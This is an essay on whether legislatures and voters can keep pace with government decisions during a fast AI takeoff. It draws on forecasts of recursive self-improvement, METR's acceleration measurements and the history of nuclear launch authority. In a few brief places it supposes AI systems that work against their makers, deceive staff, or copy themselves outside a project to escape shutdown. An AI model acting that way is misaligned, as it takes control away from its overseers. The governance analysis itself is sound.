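# Whether democratic deliberation can keep pace with decisions during a fast AI takeoff

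## The argument and the terms it uses

Several AI companies want to build AI systems that can do AI research. If they succeed, each generation of systems could help design the next, and advances that now take years might take months. Governments would have to decide whether to build, use, share or stop such systems, and they might have to decide faster than a legislature can hold hearings or voters can form a view. One fear is that a few officials would then decide alone, even in a democracy, and even if its government ran the leading AI project. Different writers have argued for parts of this view or doubted parts of it, and some have done both.

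Suppose that the United States government runs the leading AI project and that it is early August. The project's staff report that their newest system can take over the next round of research. Copies of it would design, train and test its successor while people read the results. Intelligence agencies estimate that a rival state's project is six weeks behind, and Congress is in recess for another five weeks. In this scenario, AI progress already runs at ten times today's pace, an acceleration factor of ten, so five weeks bring nearly a year's worth of advances. The President can approve the plan, refuse it or wait for Congress, but waiting would use up most of the lead. If the President approves it, members of Congress will return in September to find that a system few of them had heard of has spent five weeks building its successor.

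*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) tells a longer story of this kind, in which a fictional American company automates its research while a Chinese rival trails by two months. Within the government, the President and his advisers know most about the work. Congress starts sending subpoenas only after a whistleblower leaks a memo to the press. The White House responds by expanding its contract with the company to create an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government employees. This committee hears the case for and against switching off a system that may be working against its makers. Kokotajlo and colleagues wanted a concrete story and say they are not particularly attached to this one. It shows how some well-informed people imagine the decision being made, but it isn't evidence that the decision would go that way.

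### What the terms mean

An intelligence explosion is a sharp speed-up of AI progress caused by AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe this as a loop. As AI systems get better and faster at research, they enlarge the effective research workforce, which then produces still better systems. Chan and colleagues expect the loop to run through software first, because better software can go back into the research almost at once, whereas new chips and data centres take years to build.

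A fast takeoff here means that AI goes from roughly human-level to far more capable in months or less, too short a time for the normal cycle of lawmaking and elections. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term more narrowly. In his scheme, which the online post *Superintelligence 6* sets out for readers of his book, a takeoff lasting months or years is "moderate", and a "fast" one is much shorter. Months are still short for lawmaking, given that members of the House of Representatives serve for two years and senators for six. The argument depends on a fast takeoff, which would not follow from an intelligence explosion that began and then faded, perhaps because good ideas became harder to find.

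A government-controlled project is a leading AI development effort that one national government owns or directs. Such a project is hypothetical, since private companies run the frontier projects today. But Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, notes that a US congressional commission called in 2024 for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive work. The government would not have to buy the companies. On a literal reading of the Defense Production Act, a president could make them accept defence contracts and direct scarce computing power to one project over others. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that people dispute whether this would work in practice, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

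Supposing that the government controls AGI is useful because it rules out the easy answer that public ownership would be enough to give the public control. In *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?*, Lazar and Pascal (2024) object that "a few people at even fewer tech companies" are choosing whether to build AGI, and they want the public to make that choice. But they also warn that "democratic inputs are not the same as democratic control", since whoever accepts the inputs still sets the agenda. They had companies in mind, but the warning seems to apply equally to a president's staff who consult Congress on questions that the staff have picked.

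In democratic deliberation, the public and legislators weigh reasons before a binding decision, with information and a chance to object. The political theorists Gutmann and Thompson, in *What Deliberative Democracy Means*, treat giving reasons as central. In their account, citizens offer reasons and answer other people's, or insist that their representatives do, so that the laws that bind everyone have a justification. Neither a snap vote nor an opinion poll meets this standard.

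Authorization is a decision by elected legislators that permits or forbids an act before anyone does it. Accountability after the fact is the reporting, investigation, court review, elections and reversal that can follow the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* credits Hanna Pitkin with treating authorization and accountability as the two dimensions of formal representation. For Pitkin, authorization concerns how someone becomes a representative, so an elected president has authorization for a great deal. The narrower sense defined here is more useful for the August decision, because winning an election on other issues is a poor sign that the country wanted AI systems to take over AI research.

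A decision can have deliberation, authorization or accountability after the fact without having all three. Congress first passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, with the Korean War in mind. If a president used it to take charge of AI development and the courts agreed, the takeover would have authorization of a sort, but from legislators who had no occasion to deliberate about AI. If the President instead says yes in August without any vote, sends Congress a full report in September, and then answers for the decision at hearings, in court and at the next election, the decision has accountability after the fact but no authorization.

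A country can also deliberate for years and authorize nothing. In *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, Tom Davidson, who works on AI governance at the research organisation Forethought, told Gultasli that American politicians have argued about AI regulation for some time, but Congress has been largely unable to pass anything meaningful. So the lack of a debate beforehand does not by itself make a decision undemocratic, because a valid law may already authorize it or a court may overturn it a month later. An argument that fast AI progress would defeat democratic control has to deal with both possibilities.

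### The five premises

The argument runs as follows.

1. AI progress in a fast takeoff would outrun lawmaking.
2. Some decisions in that period would be both urgent and hard to reverse.
3. Legislatures and publics could not weigh those decisions in time.
4. The decisions would therefore fall to a few executive officials: the head of government, ministers or cabinet secretaries, and the national-security staff who advise them.
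5. Accountability after the fact could not repair this.

Conclusion: control by a democratic government would not amount to democratic control.

The argument also assumes that control is democratic only if legislators and the public can either weigh a decision before it binds them or undo it afterwards. Someone who thinks electing the president is enough could accept all five premises and still reject the conclusion. Even if the conclusion is true, a democratic government in the lead might be much better than an authoritarian one, and Davidson thinks it would be.

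The argument also assumes that nobody settled the matter earlier. If Congress had passed a law two years before, forbidding the handover of research to AI systems or permitting it under conditions, the President in August would be acting under that law, perhaps one passed after a long debate. Chan and colleagues base their main advice on the possibility of acting early. They argue that progress in an intelligence explosion "would outpace normal policymaking", so governments must prepare in advance and put the preparations into effect as evidence comes in.

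That is close to a statement of premise 1, and it comes partly from inside the industry, since researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic helped write the paper. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, takes a similar view. In July, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on an essay for which he spoke. The essay lists governments' lack of time to deal with policy among the problems that a slower timeline would ease, and Larsen would like the development to take perhaps a decade instead of a single year. Doubts about premise 1 mostly concern whether the speed-up would happen or last, and estimates differ widely. Chan and colleagues name four things that could hold it back: diminishing returns to research, limits on computing power and data, tasks that resist automation, and steps that take time, such as long training runs. They call the existing evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed.

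The word "both" matters in premise 2 because only decisions that are both urgent and hard to reverse create a problem for democratic control. Congress can debate a hard-to-reverse decision later if it can wait, and legislators can correct officials who act quickly on one that is easy to reverse. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect urgent, hard-to-reverse decisions in rapid succession, on matters including new weapons of mass destruction and the rights of digital minds. They accept that people could leave some of these decisions, though not all, until much better AI advice was available. Chan and colleagues mention that AI systems might also become superhuman in narrow fields such as mathematics long before they do so generally, which would give society longer to respond.

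A further problem with urgency is that someone has to vouch for it. In the August case, the pressure comes almost entirely from the estimate that the rival is six weeks behind, and the people who hold that estimate are the ones who want to act. Marsh's *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post on the blog of the group behind *AI 2027*, makes the related point that leaders of a government racing against China can more easily claim that strategy requires them to keep the best models to themselves, and that openness would slow the country down. So premise 2 might be false of a particular decision while everyone outside a small circle has to treat it as true.

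MacAskill and Moorhouse give the best short case for premise 3. They observe that technology would speed up while people and their institutions mostly would not, and they compare this to living through the same technological change while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Official calendars are part of the problem. The US Food and Drug Administration must give at least 15 days' notice of an advisory committee meeting, which may help explain why a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine came almost a month after the trial results. If progress were ten times faster, five months' worth at today's pace would happen during those 15 days.

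Ignorance makes it harder for democratic deliberation to keep pace. Marsh estimated in 2025 that only a handful of people across all three branches of the US government understood what was happening in AI. Davidson, in his interview with Gultasli, points out that a speed-up through better algorithms needs no new buildings, so outsiders might not notice it. They would presumably be even less likely to notice if it happened in a secret government project.

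Davidson is also the main doubter of premise 3 among these writers. He suggests that AI systems could represent governments in negotiations and produce a proposal within a day, leaving the final decision to human leaders. This would speed up bargaining, but it would do less to help members of Congress and voters find out what is at stake and make up their minds, which takes longer. He also suggests that AI could help inform citizens, which matters more for premise 3, but he presents this only as a hope.

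Premise 4 can hold without anyone seizing power. If a decision cannot wait and the legislature cannot make it, whoever can act will make it, and in most governments that is the executive. Davidson warns that handing authority to one trusted leader who can move fast is tempting but "an extremely dangerous path". Chan and colleagues add a second mechanism, in which existing checks between branches of government stop working once one actor can vastly out-think the others.

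Even careful designs for a government project involve few people. Hastings-Woodhouse would send reports of dangerous capabilities to a board of technical experts and to selected executive-branch staff. The proposal is based partly on CRITIC, an emergency channel that in its first year cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. Congress would give the board legal power to approve or refuse the training of new models, and the board would make the decisions after that. This improves on a president acting alone because legislators would have chosen who decides, but they would not weigh the decisions themselves.

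Marsh is less worried, at least about the United States, which he considers "structurally fairly coup-resistant", and he thinks much of the danger comes from heads of AI companies acting in secret. Both points seem reasonable. But the first is more relevant to coups than to premise 4, because a president could lawfully make every decision of the takeoff with a few advisers and still leave office on schedule. The second is somewhat weaker if the government controls the project, because officials could then act in secret too.

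Premise 5 is included because officials who act alone still have to answer for their decisions later. Whether that is enough depends on what can still be corrected by then. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies that trained large models to share safety-test results with the government, and his successor revoked it in January 2025. A later government could easily change course after either decision. A decision to let AI systems design their successors might be harder to reverse if, by the time of the first hearing, there had been several generations of successors and nobody could say how to go back. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that institutions' usual method of learning by trial and error would be too slow.

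The best reason for doubt these writers give is that powerful AI might spread. Chan and colleagues think this could help preserve checks on power, and they want citizens and civil society to have timely access to systems that can detect and contest unlawful uses of AI. Courts and congressional investigators would have some chance of catching up if their tools were nearly as good as the executive's, but much less if a secret project kept its best systems to itself.

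## How fast AI progress would have to be to outrun lawmaking

Premise 1 is that AI progress in a fast takeoff would outrun lawmaking. That depends on how much progress sped up and for how long. Twice today's pace for a few months would hardly be a problem for a legislature. Ten times today's pace for two years would bring twenty years of advances within one term of the House of Representatives. It makes sense to work out which speeds would be too fast for lawmakers before asking how likely those speeds are, because some people who doubt that AI progress would run away still think it could become dangerously fast.

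### A century in ten years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate a tenfold speed-up by imagining the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in the ten years after 1925. Astronauts first walk on the moon in mid-1929. The first atomic bomb test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission, and the Second World War lasts about seven months. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours instead of thirteen days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that had they been forced to decide within twenty-four hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

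The harm in the replay comes from people and institutions staying slow while technology speeds up, which MacAskill and Moorhouse call "asymmetric acceleration". If everything had run ten times faster, including people, the same events would just have happened sooner. Most of a legislature's work stays slow, because members have to read a bill, hear witnesses, find out what their constituents think and bargain with each other.

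The replay is useful for showing how little time people would have to think if events sped up tenfold along with the research. A seven-month world war is hard to take literally, because armies and shipyards would not have moved ten times faster just because physicists did.

### Converting lawmaking time

The same calculation works for legislation. Multiplying the time a legislature takes by the acceleration factor gives the progress that happens meanwhile, measured by how long it would take at today's pace. The table shows the results for round figures: two weeks for an emergency statute, two years for an ordinary bill, and four years for a president's term.

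| | Twice today's pace | Five times | Ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency statute (two weeks) | 4 weeks | 10 weeks | 20 weeks |
| Ordinary bill (two years) | 4 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| Presidential term (four years) | 8 years | 20 years | 40 years |

MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the best AI models of early 2023 did little better than guessing on a set of hard science questions, and that two years later the best models outscored people with doctoral training. At ten times that pace, the same change would take about ten weeks. Congress would have to pass a bill that now takes two years in those ten weeks for AI to advance no further in the meantime than it does now.

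Even if AI progress were ten times faster, the two weeks needed for the emergency statute would bring less than five months' worth of progress at today's rate. That is less than occurs now while a legislature considers an AI bill at its normal speed. So the table supports premise 1 for ordinary lawmaking, but it is much weaker evidence that a legislature could not act at all. However, members who pass a law in two weeks may authorize something they have had little chance to deliberate about.

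These sums also leave out that faster AI research may not bring equally fast change in the rest of the world, which is what laws have to deal with. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter to the wider economy. They think AI is more likely to race ahead first at tasks whose results are easy to check, such as software and mathematics, while progress on messier work stays slow. MacAskill and Moorhouse likewise expect smaller gains where research depends on slow or expensive experiments, as drug development does. At a factor of ten, then, Congress might have years to settle the rules for new medicines but only weeks to deal with software that finds security holes. Cunningham and colleagues add that narrow progress might lead to broad progress,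 for example if a system trying to do well on tests discovered a much more efficient way of learning.

This discount doesn't apply to every decision. When the decision is whether AI systems should design their own successors, as in the August case, the pace of AI research is what matters, so the table needs no adjustment.

### How the pace could reach ten times today's

The best-known route to a factor of ten is a loop in which AI systems do the research that improves AI software. Chan and colleagues, who describe this loop, estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at about today's running costs, a single leading company could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers on the chips it already has. The leading companies now employ thousands. The result would depend on whether these systems found improvements faster than improvements became harder to find.

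The returns to research effort, or r, is the number of times the quality of AI software doubles each time research effort doubles. If effort doubles every year and r is 1.4, software quality doubles 1.4 times a year. Once AI systems do all the research, better software also increases research effort, because the same chips can run more AI researchers or better ones. If r is above 1, each doubling of effort then leads to more than one doubling of software quality, which more than doubles effort again, so each doubling takes less time than the last. If r is exactly 1, progress continues at a constant rate, and if r is below 1, it slows.

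Chan and colleagues model the growth of software quality, A, as dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ, a form economists use for innovation in general. E is research labour, λ measures how much extra labour adds at a given moment, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Under full automation, E grows in proportion to A, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). This rate rises over time if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r, defined as λ/β, is above 1.

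Chan and colleagues use estimates from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates of r, based on historical data from three subfields of AI research, range from 1.2 to 1.9. Averaging across the subfields gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, a difference of 0.39. Each doubling of software quality then raises the growth rate by about 31 percent, so the next doubling takes about 76 percent as long. Chan and colleagues start with a doubling time of 4.5 months, a recent estimate for software improvements alone. Progress would be more than ten times as fast as today about 17 months after full automation, when a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

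Most of the speed-up in this calculation comes late. On the same figures, the pace of AI progress would reach twice today's after nine or ten months, five times after about fifteen, and ten times after about seventeen. A bill that took two years to pass, introduced on the day of full automation, would still be about seven months from passage when the pace reached ten times today's. For most of the first year, progress would be only somewhat faster than before, which might help legislators prepare or might persuade them that they had time.

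The 17 months begin only at full automation, which hasn't happened. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that its AI systems completed 26 percent of its research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1 percent in March. They also note that GPT-6, OpenAI's latest model, fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete. They think full automation is possible within a few years and that policymakers should take the possibility seriously, but they don't predict it.

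### Why the estimate could be wrong

The estimates of r are highly uncertain. The 90 percent intervals for the three subfields are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. In the first two, r could quite possibly be below 1, in which case progress would fade. Halving the difference between λ and β would also lengthen the wait for a tenfold pace from 17 months to more than two and a half years.

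Chan and colleagues give reasons why estimates of r could be too high or too low. The historical data come from years when companies were also adding chips very quickly, and some apparent software improvements may have worked only because of the extra chips, which would make the true r lower. The true r could be higher because most estimates leave out improvements that companies make to a model after its main training. They also ignore the possibility that one brilliant researcher can do what any number of mediocre ones cannot.

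The calculation leaves out computing power and data, either of which could invalidate it. Researchers need chips to run experiments, and it is unclear whether those experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs. If they do, the limited data available suggest that software improvements alone could not set off an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues also expect that, on current trends, new internet data will arrive too slowly after 2028 to sustain even today's pace of progress. AI systems can generate their own training data for coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, but this may work less well in fields such as biology. Some research tasks may also resist automation, in which case the speed of the people still doing them could limit overall progress.

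Long training runs are perhaps the hardest obstacle to reconcile with a forecast of a year's progress every five weeks. A frontier model can take three months or more to train, and at that speed about two and a half years' worth of progress would have to happen during a single three-month run. Companies might avoid the problem by repeatedly improving the same model instead of training a new one, though Chan and colleagues say nobody knows how far this would go.

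If the doublings continue past the seventeenth month, they keep getting shorter, and infinitely many fit into about 19 months. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their model breaks down at that extreme. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) argues that such runaway growth is harder to get than these models suggest, because improvement happens in rounds and each round takes time. If the length of a round, which he calls the generation time, never falls below some minimum, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. Growth can therefore reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks quickly toward zero. Ord doubts that it can, since designing better training takes months and developing the next generation of chip-making equipment can take decades.

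Ord finds it plausible that AI progress would accelerate for a while, settle at a much faster but steady rate, and later level off. This is evidence against the most extreme intelligence explosion scenarios, but it does little to help a legislature. The last column of the table shows a steady tenfold pace. Ord points out that even without a runaway, a tenfold speed-up would pack a decade of progress into each year and bring many of the same dangers.

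### What the measurements show so far

Cunningham and colleagues tried to find out whether the loop is already strong enough to keep speeding itself up without more people or chips. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. In the past, each doubling of the effective computing power behind a model, through better algorithms or more chips, has gone with a gain of about 4.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, a 4.5-point gain would have to double research effort, which means raising it by about 15 percent per point.

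Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure at 9 percent, short of the 15 percent needed for the loop to accelerate progress by itself. They base this on the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, and on a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive. They think fourfold is very likely too high, so the true figure was probably even lower, but they also think it has been rising. Progress could still speed up a lot as long as companies keep adding chips and staff.

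Until recently, there was little evidence that AI progress had sped up. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, August 2026) reported that Anthropic's tests showed a faster trend but Epoch AI's independent index did not. It also raised the possibility that fully automating AI R&D would only sustain the current trend. That same month, Anthropic said in a risk report that it did not believe its models had doubled the pace of its progress.

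METR, a nonprofit that assesses risks from AI, then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. It reported on 5 November that scores for the company's models had been improving 1.9 times faster since October 2025 than before, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. The 95 percent interval for that estimate is 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, attributed perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, and found no convincing evidence of a major bottleneck in the coming year. The Indian Express article also reports that staff using the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what they had said a few months earlier. These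 self-ratings come from interviews and informal polls, and they are hard to reconcile with a company that is progressing about twice as fast, unless something other than staff output is limiting its progress.

In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement), the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez points to further limits of METR's finding. It covers one company, where people still run the research, and the kinds of task that are easy to measure. METR's own range for the true speed-up is 1.3 to 3. Part of the evidence also comes from models that the public has never seen, which may be why an index of public models had shown no effect by August.

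Anthropic's position has also changed. Its safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company said in a November filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

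The first column of the table now seems to describe at least one company. If a bill took two years to pass, that company would meanwhile make nearly four years of progress at its earlier pace. The result also casts doubt on Chan and colleagues' starting assumption that the pace is still ordinary on the day of full automation. But going from a twofold to a tenfold speedup is a much larger step, and METR did not study whether that will happen.

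### What people expect

Forecasters have mostly been cautious about the larger step. In an August 2025 exercise cited by Cunningham and colleagues, experts gave a median 20 percent chance that effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, people with strong records at prediction, gave 8 percent. METR's report may have raised these estimates since then. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 percent chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028, although he was forecasting a capability and not a rate of progress.

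An older survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), asked researchers about the argument for an intelligence explosion. They were asked how likely it was that, once human-level AI existed, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. The median answer was between 41 and 60 percent, or roughly even odds, in each of the three rounds since 2016. Five years is long enough for elections and ordinary bills, so some of the researchers who agreed may have had something slower than a fast takeoff in mind.

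Politics could also slow the process. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition in the United States stopped at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. The public did not have to wait for Congress to do this. Such opposition would matter a great deal if progress depended on more chips, but it would do much less to slow a loop that ran on better software and the chips companies already had.

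A legislature that waited for proof of an intelligence explosion would have trouble recognising it. Ord argues that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because the outcome depends on how the returns behave later. Small differences near the threshold lead to very different results, and the available measures of AI ability are rough. He suggests requiring companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training. Congress currently has less information than that. Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind METR's 80 percent figure from the public report, including the majority of the evidence METR found most convincing.

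## Which decisions could not wait, and what nuclear weapons show

If progress ran at ten times today's pace, about twenty years' worth of progress at today's rate would happen before an ordinary bill passed. This delay threatens democratic control only if a decision cannot wait for the bill and nobody can undo it afterwards. Premise 2 is that a fast takeoff would bring some decisions like this.

A government that controlled the leading AI project would face at least seven kinds of decision. The table shows what usually sets the deadline for each, whether officials could undo the decision, and which earlier choice helped create the deadline. The entries are rough because no government has made most of these decisions.

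| Decision | What usually sets the deadline | Can officials undo it? | Earlier choice behind the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand research to AI systems | A rival's progress | At first, but less with each generation of systems | Building such a system without agreeing when to use it |
| Use systems inside the government | The government's own plans | Mostly, until staff depend on them | Adopting them before setting rules |
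| Use systems in war | An adversary in wartime, the government's plans in peacetime | They can withdraw a weapon but not an attack | Equipping the armed forces with AI |
| Give allies or the public access | Often nothing, sometimes a threat that others must defend against | They can cut off access to a server but cannot recall copies | Keeping the system secret from those who would need it |
| Respond to a loss of control | The technology | They can reverse a shutdown, but perhaps not an escape | Running the system without a tested way to stop it |
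| Respond to a rival | The rival, as intelligence agencies see it | They can reopen talks but cannot take back sabotage | Racing without a channel for talks |
| Pause development | The step that the pause is meant to prevent | Yes, but they may not regain a lost lead | Setting no stopping point in advance |

### What makes a decision urgent

Only a loss of control has a deadline that comes from the technology itself. If a system began copying itself to computers outside the project, staff might have hours or less to stop it, which is too little time for a vote. But their first step would be to shut the system down, and they could restart it the next day if the alarm proved false. Congress could then take its time deciding whether to allow a restart. This is less reassuring if the system has already spread, because stopping it might mean cutting off networks that hospitals and banks use.

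In the August case, the decision is urgent because of the rival. The new system could do the research just as well in September, so without a rival the President would lose little by waiting. The rival also makes a pause harder to undo, because staff could resume work at any time but might never regain their lead if the rival had kept going.

Whether officials could reverse the handover of research would depend on how soon they tried. In the first week, people could take back the work they had been doing the week before. After five weeks, the newest system would be the product of a great deal of research that no person had done, and staff might not understand it well enough to continue the work themselves.

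Decisions about access are usually easier to delay. A government that refuses to share a system in August can share it in October. But if it publishes the system's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, it cannot get them back, because anyone might have kept a copy. Waiting is therefore the cautious choice unless other people need the system to protect themselves. For example, the system might have found security holes in software that power companies use, and a rival might be about to find the same ones.

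Premise 2 is most convincing for war and hostile acts against a rival. A president who learned that an enemy was about to disable US air defences might have days to decide whether to strike first with an untried AI system, and no later vote could undo the strike. The premise seems true of some decisions on the list, but several others would be either urgent or irreversible, but not both.

The government would also be partly responsible for many of the deadlines. The President is in a hurry in August because the project spent years building a system that could take over research, and nobody settled what to do if it worked. Congress could have debated that at any time in those years. Even the rival may be hurrying partly because it sees the United States racing. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some measures, such as agreements to share power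 once AGI exists, are feasible only before an intelligence explosion begins, so the best time to deliberate might pass before anyone felt hurried.

Governments have already had to make urgent, irreversible decisions about a new technology, nuclear weapons. They had almost no time to debate one of these decisions, and although they had years to debate another, officials kept the decision secret from nearly everyone who could have debated it.

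### Ten minutes to launch

The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, reports estimates that a US president would have less than ten minutes to respond to a nuclear attack. Missiles from Russia would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and missiles from submarines near the coast might take half that. Detecting the attack, confirming it and sending out the order would take up much of the flight time.

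In *All the King's Weapons*, Mackenzie Knight-Boyle (2025) of the Federation of American Scientists describes how the United States would decide whether to launch nuclear weapons in response to a missile attack. Satellites would detect the heat of the missile engines almost at once and send the data to military command centres. Officers there would judge how likely it was that an attack had begun and, if they were confident enough, bring senior officials and then the President into a conference. The commander of US nuclear forces would probably brief the President on the options. The President would choose from a book of prepared strikes that a military aide always carries nearby, or ask for something else, and would then use a code to prove his identity. The Pentagon could send the order to launch crews within about a minute. Land-based missiles could launch two minutes after the crews received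 it, and could not be recalled.

The US President can order a nuclear launch without consulting anyone, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order. Five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 land-based missiles, and two crews are enough to launch them, so the other three could refuse without preventing the launch. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, said the system was "designed for speed and decisiveness. It's not designed to debate the decision."

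The president had this power before warning times were short. President Truman took control of the bomb in August 1945, and the National Security Council, a body of the president's own advisers, wrote the rule down in 1948. The Soviet Union had no bomb until 1949, and the US bomber force planned on taking 40 to 45 days to go to war. Knight-Boyle thinks a major reason for Truman's move was that others had left him out of much of the planning for the first bombs. The need for a fast response became the main justification later, during the Cold War.

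The president can also order the first use of nuclear weapons when no missiles are on their way, a decision that would not have to be fast. After a Soviet attack on Europe, the president would have had two or three days to decide, according to a 1985 American estimate cited in van Buuren's *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* (2025). That would be long enough to involve some legislators. Officers who received a sudden order could delay it by asking questions, and the law requires them to refuse an illegal order. But the Congressional Research Service expects legal doubts to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to refusal. Current reform proposals focus on preventing an unwise first strike, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War?* notes, and members of Congress introduced several bills on first use in 2025.

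Even the ten-minute deadline is partly a result of strategy. Missiles in fixed silos are easy targets, so a president has to launch them before the enemy's missiles land. Submarines at sea could retaliate days or weeks later, and India plans to retaliate only after a delay. The main argument for speed is that an attack on the capital might kill everyone with authority to respond, and an enemy who expected this might be more tempted to attack. Van Buuren calls the result a paradox, because the principle that an elected civilian should decide leaves one person to decide in a hurry, before an attack kills the civilian leaders.

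In the 1950s, there seemed to be so little time to respond to an attack that President Eisenhower gave some commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons if they could not reach him. In 1961 McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's national security adviser, warned that a commander facing a Russian attack "could start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Later presidents gradually withdrew these permissions, and the last formal one appears to have ended in 1992. Better warning systems and communications helped make this possible because they gave the president a better chance of making the decision himself. Better monitoring of an AI project might similarly help elected officials make decisions themselves, by giving them earlier notice of what was coming.

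### Dahl and Scarry

The political theorist Robert Dahl asked whether nuclear weapons were too complicated for democracy. In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), he argues against handing such matters to experts, whom he calls guardians after the philosopher-rulers in Plato's *Republic*. In *Las armas nucleares* (1985), a lecture drawn from the book, he says guardians would need moral understanding, technical knowledge and the will to pursue the public good. Nuclear experts have no special claim to moral understanding, which is needed to decide which targets are permissible or when surrender would be better than fighting on.

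Dahl also doubts that technical knowledge settles as much as experts think. Suppose one strategy would very probably prevent nuclear war, but if it failed, nearly every American would die. Another would be less likely to prevent war, but a war would kill about a quarter of the population. Expertise cannot determine which is better. He adds that US officials fitted missiles with several warheads each, against the advice of critics who relied mostly on common sense. The Soviet Union did the same, and the Pentagon later suggested that both sides go back to single warheads.

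This applies quite directly to the August decision. The project's staff may have the best estimate of how likely the new system is to deceive them, but their training doesn't help them decide how much of that risk the country should accept to stay ahead of a rival. Dahl's argument has little to do with warning times, however. He also distinguishes guardians, whose power the people cannot take back, from officials to whom a democracy has delegated power but over whom it keeps some control. An elected president with ten minutes to decide is closer to a delegated official than to a guardian. Even so, in a 1953 essay that Arms Control Wonk (2016) quotes, Dahl treated it as plain fact that democratic processes did not work effectively on atomic energy.

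Elaine Scarry, a professor at Harvard, goes further in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014). She argues that nuclear weapons and democracy cannot coexist because the weapons are "out of ratio", meaning they let a very small number of people kill a very large number. She explains in Harvard Magazine's *Nuclear weapons are incompatible with the U.S. constitution and democracy* (2014) that the US Constitution restrained war in two ways. Congress had to declare it, and then citizens had to be willing to fight it. A nuclear launch needs neither Congress nor willing soldiers. She wants every country to give up the weapons.

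The weak point is her account of why Congress lost its power over war. She notes that Congress has not formally declared war since the invention of the bomb, but the United States has since fought several long conventional wars that Congress had plenty of time to debate. *Absolute power*, a review in Business Standard, objects that Congress gave up most of its war-making power long ago. *Bomb Control*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that presidents have, when there was time, talked informally with congressional leaders about using nuclear weapons. That is somewhat reassuring, but it depends on each president choosing to do it.

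Her evidence on secrecy is stronger. Scarry counts nine occasions, from Eisenhower to Nixon, on which a president considered using nuclear weapons or came close to nuclear war. The public knew about only one of them at the time, the Cuban Missile Crisis. The others came to light 30 or 40 years later. She suggests that presidents should have to report, perhaps every year, how often they considered a nuclear option. This rule would not lengthen the ten minutes, but voters would learn about close calls while they could still act on them.

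### The Manhattan Project and Congress

The government first funded atomic research in February 1940, with $6,000, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The first bomb fell on Hiroshima in August 1945. In those five and a half years, Americans voted in three national elections without knowing that the project existed.

President Roosevelt left broad policy on uranium to a group of five: Vice President Henry Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, Army Chief of Staff George Marshall, and two scientists who ran wartime research, Vannevar Bush and James Conant. The group, which Atomic Archive calls the Top Policy Group, had no member from Congress. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the government's official account of the project, dates one of its meetings to 16 December 1941, nine days after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

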